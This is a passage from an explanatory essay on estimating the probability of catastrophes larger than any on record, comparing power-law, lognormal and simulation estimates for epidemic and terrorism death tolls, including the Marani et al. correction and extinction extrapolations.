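A gap at the top of a list is therefore weak evidence by itself that the largest events have a separate mechanism. The case is much stronger when researchers can identify that mechanism without using size. Hurricanes, for example, draw energy from warm seas and can last for weeks, whereas ordinary clusters of clouds break up sooner. Sornette and Ouillon describe a study that used such criteria to separate hurricanes from other rainfall events worldwide. The largest rainfall events are rarer than a power law predicts, so hurricanes do not exceed its prediction, but their frequency falls with size much more slowly than that of other storms. Marković and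 Gros note that the existence of dragon-kings among earthquakes is still disputed.

The equivalent evidence for epidemics would be a large set of outbreaks of one disease, including those that died out, with R estimated from contact tracing in the first few generations of cases. If the outbreaks with R clearly above 1 were much larger than the rest, with few of intermediate size, that would establish a dragon-king mechanism. Planners would also get a warning that they can't get from a power law, because they could measure R while an outbreak was still small.

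## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe larger than any on record

A health ministry or an insurer usually wants to know how likely an epidemic of a given size is in any one year. The estimate combines a fitted tail with the rate at which epidemics start. Below, size means total deaths, with two exceptions. Marani and colleagues use intensity (deaths per thousand people per year), and the extinction estimates use the share of the world's population that dies in a year.

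### Recurrence times

Suppose that λ events start each year on average, and that each has a chance S(x) of exceeding x. When both are small enough for such events to be rare, the yearly probability of an event larger than x is approximately

p ≈ λ·S(x)

If an event has probability p of occurring in any given year, its recurrence time, 1/p, is the average wait between occurrences. The chance of at least one occurrence in N years is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so an event with a recurrence time of 100 years has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in any given century and a 26% chance of occurring at least twice.

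The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7. In the list that Marani and colleagues compiled, 38% of epidemics pass the threshold of 0.001. Their fitted curve gives the chance that one of those is at least as intense as the 1918 influenza:

(1 + 1.40·5.699/0.0113)^(−1/1.40) ≈ 0.0092

Multiplying by 0.38 gives about 0.35%, or 1 epidemic in 285.

Marani and colleagues combine this fixed curve with the rate of new epidemics in each 20-year window. For 2000 to 2019 they get a yearly probability of 0.114%, or a recurrence time of 879 years. This implies that about one new epidemic started every three years. Around 1918, when epidemics started about five times as often, the recurrence time was 181 years.

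The estimate therefore depends as much on the rate of epidemics as on the tail. The list has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, or 1.1 a year. That rate gives a recurrence time of about 250 years, close to the 235 years that Marani and colleagues obtained from a standard method that assumes a constant rate. The rate in the recent window makes the estimate about 3.5 times longer, but that window contains only six or seven epidemics.

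The rate and the tail also have to be estimated from events counted in the same way. Here the 38% comes from epidemics before 1946, but the rate comes from epidemics since 2000. If modern surveillance records more tiny outbreaks than older chroniclers did, fewer than 38% of recent epidemics pass the threshold, and the estimated risk is too high.

### The corrected recurrence time

In 2021, Marani and colleagues estimated the recurrence time of a 1918-like epidemic at 400 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. The *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* of March 2023 raised the estimate to its present 879 years, with an interval of 730 to 1,081 that does not overlap the original one.

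Both intervals account only for independent errors in historical death tolls and durations, because they come from refitting the curve after randomly changing each intensity by up to 50%. They leave out mistakes in the calculation, the choice of curve and threshold, uncertainty in the rate, and chance variation in which epidemics occurred during those 346 years.

The last of these is easy to estimate. The usual standard errors for a generalised Pareto fit to 151 events widen the interval to roughly 320 to 2,400 years. Allowing for the uncertainty in a rate based on six or seven epidemics widens it further, to about 250 to 3,100 years. That interval contains both the original estimate and the corrected one, and it still depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

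The error also remains in the corrected article's summary box, which gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime. The corrected text gives 17%, which is the chance, over 100 years, of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was in its first 72 weeks. Some countries might have suffered an epidemic of roughly that intensity without control measures.

### Extrapolating to human extinction

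The choice of threshold matters far more when the event is much larger than anything in the data. In a 2024 post, Grilo estimated the yearly chance that a pandemic kills everyone by fitting a power law to the years from 1500 to 2023 in which epidemics killed the largest shares of the world's population, then extending the fitted line to 100%.

| Lowest share of population killed in the years included | Years included | Estimated yearly chance of extinction |
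|---|---|---|
| 1.31% | about a dozen | 0.08% |
| 7.30% | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 7.39% | 3 | 0.001% |
| 10.1% | 2 | about 10^(−34) |

The highest estimate, 0.08% a year, is hard to believe because at that rate humanity would have had about a 1 in 3,700 chance of lasting 10,000 years. However, people in the distant past were less connected, so a pandemic could not have reached them all as easily.

The lowest estimate is an artefact of how Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over the years it lasted. A long epidemic therefore appears in the list as several years with almost the same share. The two worst years are 1520 and 1519, with 10.3% and 10.1%, and the next four are 1545 to 1548, all between 7.3% and 7.4%. A line through the two worst years is almost vertical, with an α above 30. Spreading the deaths more evenly would lower the estimated chance of extinction further, even though the epidemics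 would have killed the same number of people.

These shares also depend on the adjustment for unrecorded deaths, which multiplies the recorded toll for 1520 by about 16. The two worst years together have roughly 6 million deaths without the adjustment and about 90 million with it.

Grilo concluded that the two worst years alone were too small a sample to support an astronomically low figure, and that the data do not rule out extinction. Joshua Blake's cutoff would make the extreme probabilities much lower, and Grilo agreed with Jeff Kaufman that the colonial-era epidemics overstate natural risk today. Grilo guessed that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 10^(−10). He based that guess on biology and history, and none of the fits between the extremes in the table gives a similar figure. Kaufman was more worried about pandemics that people create, which the historical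 record cannot represent.

### Fitting several tails to the same data

A sounder procedure is to refit the tail many times and try more than one kind of curve. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in New York. The next largest attack in their data, a 2007 coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

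A simple version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people between 1968 and 2007. Above that threshold, α is about 1.4, so each of these attacks had a chance of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 0.038%, of killing at least 2,749 people. The expected number of such attacks is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 32%.

This calculation treats α, the threshold and the shape of the tail as known. To allow for uncertainty in α and the threshold, Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack from the list, to keep it from influencing the fit, and made 10,000 new lists by sampling the remaining attacks at random with replacement. They refitted the tail to each list, calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11, and averaged the results. They then repeated this with a lognormal and a stretched exponential, because statistical tests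 could not distinguish either from the power law.

| Tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen anew for each list | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Clauset and Woodard averaged over the resampled lists but not over the different curves, because averaging over curves can hide uncertainty about the tail and give falsely precise intervals. The results from the separate curves firmly support the conclusion that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier, but they leave its probability uncertain by a factor of three.

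Other choices widened the range further. A different database of attacks gave 53%, and fitting a separate tail for each type of weapon gave 56%. In the forecast for 2012 to 2021, the assumed number of attacks affected the estimate more than the choice of curve did. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack as large as September 11 was between 4% and 12%. With 2,000 a year it was between 19% and 46%, and with 10,000 it was between 64% and 94%. No attack of that size occurred during the decade.

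The method has limits even with this much data. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested its 90% intervals on simulated lists of 1,000 events. The intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of these two, the true distribution was a generalised Pareto rather than a pure power law, and the algorithm tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too fat a tail. In the other, the threshold was fixed in advance. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, noted that discussants also questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from a single distribution.

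Epidemics allow a rough version of the same comparison. In Corral's list for 1485 to 2000, 15 epidemics killed more than about 600,000 people, or one every 34 years. Combining that rate with the curves fitted to the historical record gives these recurrence times:

| Curve | More than 22 million deaths | More than 100 million | More than 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's generalised Pareto | 220 years | 550 years | 2,300 years |
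| Corral's lognormal, all 72 epidemics | 200 years | 550 years | 3,400 years |
| Corral's lognormal, 1485–2000 only | 270 years | 890 years | 8,300 years |

The two lognormals differ from each other more than the first differs from the power law, so the choice of data matters at least as much here as the choice of curve. None of the figures are adjusted for population growth, which has made a given death toll easier to reach.

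### How many people would COVID-19 kill?

Corral used the same curves to estimate the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. COVID-19 had killed about that many when he first submitted his article.

The 18 epidemics on the historical list that killed at least a million people had an average toll of 21 million. The lognormal gave an expected toll of 109 million, while a power law with α below 1 gives an infinite one. Corral offered these figures only as a mathematical exercise.

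The gap between the record and the lognormal comes from giant epidemics. They account for most of the average of an uncapped lognormal, but a short list usually has none. Capping deaths at 8 billion per epidemic would cut that average by nearly half.

The median depends much less on the choice of curve. Half of the epidemics that pass a million deaths end below 4.6 million under the lognormal and 4.2 million under Cirillo and Taleb's curve. A planner in 2020 would have got nearly the same most likely range from both.

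COVID-19 has been worse than the median epidemic that passes a million deaths, but not unusually so. According to *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in a 2025 World Bank volume), countries reported 5.42 million deaths from the disease in 2020 and 2021. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in those years, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Madhav and colleagues consider 11 to 12 million deaths caused directly by the virus to be consistent with that estimate. Deaths since then have raised the total. Under either curve, about a quarter of the epidemics that pass a million deaths also pass 14.8 million, so the death toll from COVID-19 doesn't help us choose between the curves.

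The historical curves also left out what people already knew about the disease. If a virus kills fewer than 1% of those it infects, it cannot kill more than 80 million people in a world of 8 billion without reinfecting many of them. This limit rules out an expected toll of 109 million or an infinite one. Once an epidemic has started, measurements of how fast it spreads and how often it kills are a better guide to its toll than records of past epidemics.

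### Simulating pathogens and their spread

Simulation uses that kind of information before an epidemic starts. Madhav and colleagues drew the properties of imaginary outbreaks from probability distributions based on past outbreaks, then simulated their global spread, including the effects of travel, medical care and control measures. They ran one set for influenza and new coronaviruses and another for viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Each set contains 100,000 simulations of the next year.

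Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average, 1.6 million of them through influenza. Grilo got a similar figure, 2.3 million, by applying the average death rate from epidemics since 1900 to the 2021 population. Most years have few such deaths. Epidemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of those simulated but account for 68% of the deaths.

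They also put the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, or about one every 33 to 50 years. Marani and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.8% a year, but for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 rather than one as deadly. It is also unclear what death toll the 2–3% estimate assumes for COVID-19. In the simulations, that chance corresponds to about 22 to 35 million deaths, while a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths, closer to the estimate for 2020 and 2021, has a chance of 4.2% a year.

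The simulated sizes do not follow a power law. The table gives the local exponent, the slope of the survival function between two sizes.

| Recurrence time | Deaths | Local exponent between these sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 35 years | 5.6 to 22 million | 0.4 |
| 35 to 100 years | 22 to 68 million | 0.9 |
| 200 to 1,000 years | 110 to 220 million | 2.3 |

The tail steepens because a respiratory virus can infect only so many people and kill only a certain share of them. The simulated epidemics also include a separate group of large ones. About 3.1% kill between 8 and 50 million people, but only 2.3% kill between 80,000 and 8 million, even though that range spans a factor of 100 and the higher one a factor of about 6. This is the pattern to expect when R is above 1.

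The simulations give a much higher chance than the fitted curves of a pandemic with 22 million deaths (once in 35 years instead of once in 200 to 270) and of one with 100 million (once in about 170 years instead of 550 to 890). At 220 million deaths, the simulated recurrence time is 1,000 years, about the same as under Cirillo and Taleb's curve, and beyond that the simulated tail falls faster. Someone who chooses the power law to be cautious would therefore get a lower chance than the simulations give for every pandemic below 220 million deaths.

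Simulations have a similar problem to the one the Marani correction exposed. Madhav and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by drawing subsets of 10,000 years from the 100,000 they had simulated. Those intervals measure how much the results depend on the random draws, so a longer run would narrow them without making the model more accurate. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the estimates as precise.

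Comparing this model with another gives a better idea of the uncertainty. The catastrophe-modelling company AIR Worldwide (2016) described a simulated pandemic with 22.8 million deaths as a 100-year event, whereas Madhav and colleagues give 22 million deaths a recurrence time of 35 years. The figures are not strictly comparable because AIR Worldwide ranked events by financial loss, but the threefold gap is as large as the one between the curves that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorism. Outsiders also cannot check much of the World Bank chapter's model because the code is proprietary.

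### Whether prudence favours the fatter tail

If the record is not enough to tell whether a power law or a lognormal is right, one can still argue for using the power law out of caution. It gives a higher probability to a catastrophe larger than any on record, and preparing too little for a catastrophe is usually worse than preparing too much.

Corral accepts that the power law is the more conservative choice for the most extreme events, but says that choosing conservatively is a different problem from finding the right distribution. A cautious planner can use the historical list without fitting a curve. Of the 72 epidemics on it that reached a thousand deaths, one went on to kill 138 million, a chance of 1.4%. Among those that reached 10,000 deaths, the chance is about 2%. These figures are as unreliable as the list, but they are large enough to justify preparation.

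Corral is right that caution is not evidence. The consequences of being wrong should affect how a planner acts on a probability, and including them in the probability as well counts them twice. Doing so also makes hazards hard to compare. If an analyst picks the fattest plausible tail for epidemics and the best-fitting tail for earthquakes, money will move towards epidemics whether or not they are the greater danger.

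An infinite mean also prevents analysts from using expected benefits to choose between measures. If the expected number of deaths is infinite, a measure that prevents a tiny fixed share of them has the same infinite expected benefit as one that prevents a large share. Imposing an upper limit on deaths makes the mean finite, but the estimated benefits then depend on the limit chosen.

There is still something right in the argument. A planner who gives the power law only a modest chance of being correct should not ignore it. Suppose the planner gives a 20% weight to Cirillo and Taleb's curve and 80% to the lognormal fitted to 1485–2000. The yearly chance of an epidemic with more than a billion deaths is then

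0.2 × 0.044% + 0.8 × 0.012% ≈ 0.018%

or one in about 5,400 years. Nearly half of this comes from the curve with the 20% weight, and the proportion rises with the size of the disaster. Weighting the curves in this way takes the fat tail seriously without treating it as established, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them. It makes sense to publish the separate estimates too, for the reason that Clauset and Woodard gave.

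### Whether the same process still operates

All the estimates from historical lists assume that future epidemics will resemble past ones. Changes can affect the rate of new epidemics, the shape of the tail, or both, and a change in the rate affects the risk differently from a change in the tail.

A change in how often epidemics start is simple to account for. Some evidence suggests that diseases are passing from animals to people more often because of deforestation, intensive livestock farming and closer contact with wildlife. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new epidemics became three times as frequent, the recurrence time of a 1918-like epidemic would fall from 879 years to 292.

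A change in the tail can easily outweigh this. If medicine raised the α of their curve from 0.71 to 1 above an intensity of 0.03, without changing the frequency of epidemics at that intensity, epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza would become about 4.6 times rarer. Vaccines and antibiotics plausibly have such an effect, because they help most in epidemics that last long enough for people to use them. Marani and colleagues' list omits epidemics that medicine ended, so their estimate applies to a new disease against which no vaccine or treatment works.

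Travel has the opposite effect. In 2003 a guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people there with SARS. Six of them took international flights, and within days of the first reported case there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. A medieval outbreak would have taken months or years to spread that far. But surveillance and contact tracing are much better than they were, which is partly why Corral thinks statistics on old epidemics have limited relevance unless people repeat the mistakes of the Middle Ages.

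Detecting a change in the tail is difficult. Madhav and colleagues show that the distribution fitted to cases in animal-borne outbreaks has a longer and heavier tail when the record covers 1970–2020 than when it covers 1970–1995. They point out that the outbreaks may have become more severe, or the larger sample may have come closer to the true distribution. If the data are fat-tailed, a larger sample would produce this effect even if the underlying process had not changed. Comparing equally large samples from different periods would remove the effect of sample size.

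The number of deadly terrorist attacks rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. This supports Clauset and Woodard's decision to vary the rate of attacks and keep the tail of the size distribution fixed, at least for moderately large attacks. For epidemics, researchers could similarly check whether the share of small outbreaks that grow tenfold has changed.

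No such check is possible for engineered pathogens. The World Bank chapter leaves out laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, which is partly why it describes its estimates as a lower bound. The main alternative is to ask people for forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) and experts estimated the risk by 2100.

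| An engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.85% | 4% |
| Kills everyone | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' forecasts imply that a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity has about a 1% chance of going on to kill everyone, and the experts' forecasts imply about 25%. If deaths followed a power law, these chances of a tenfold increase would correspond to α ≈ 1.9 and α ≈ 0.6. The experts' α is almost the same as Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, but this is probably a coincidence. Whether an engineered pathogen could kill everyone depends on what its makers could build and who could escape it, and past epidemics provide little information about either.
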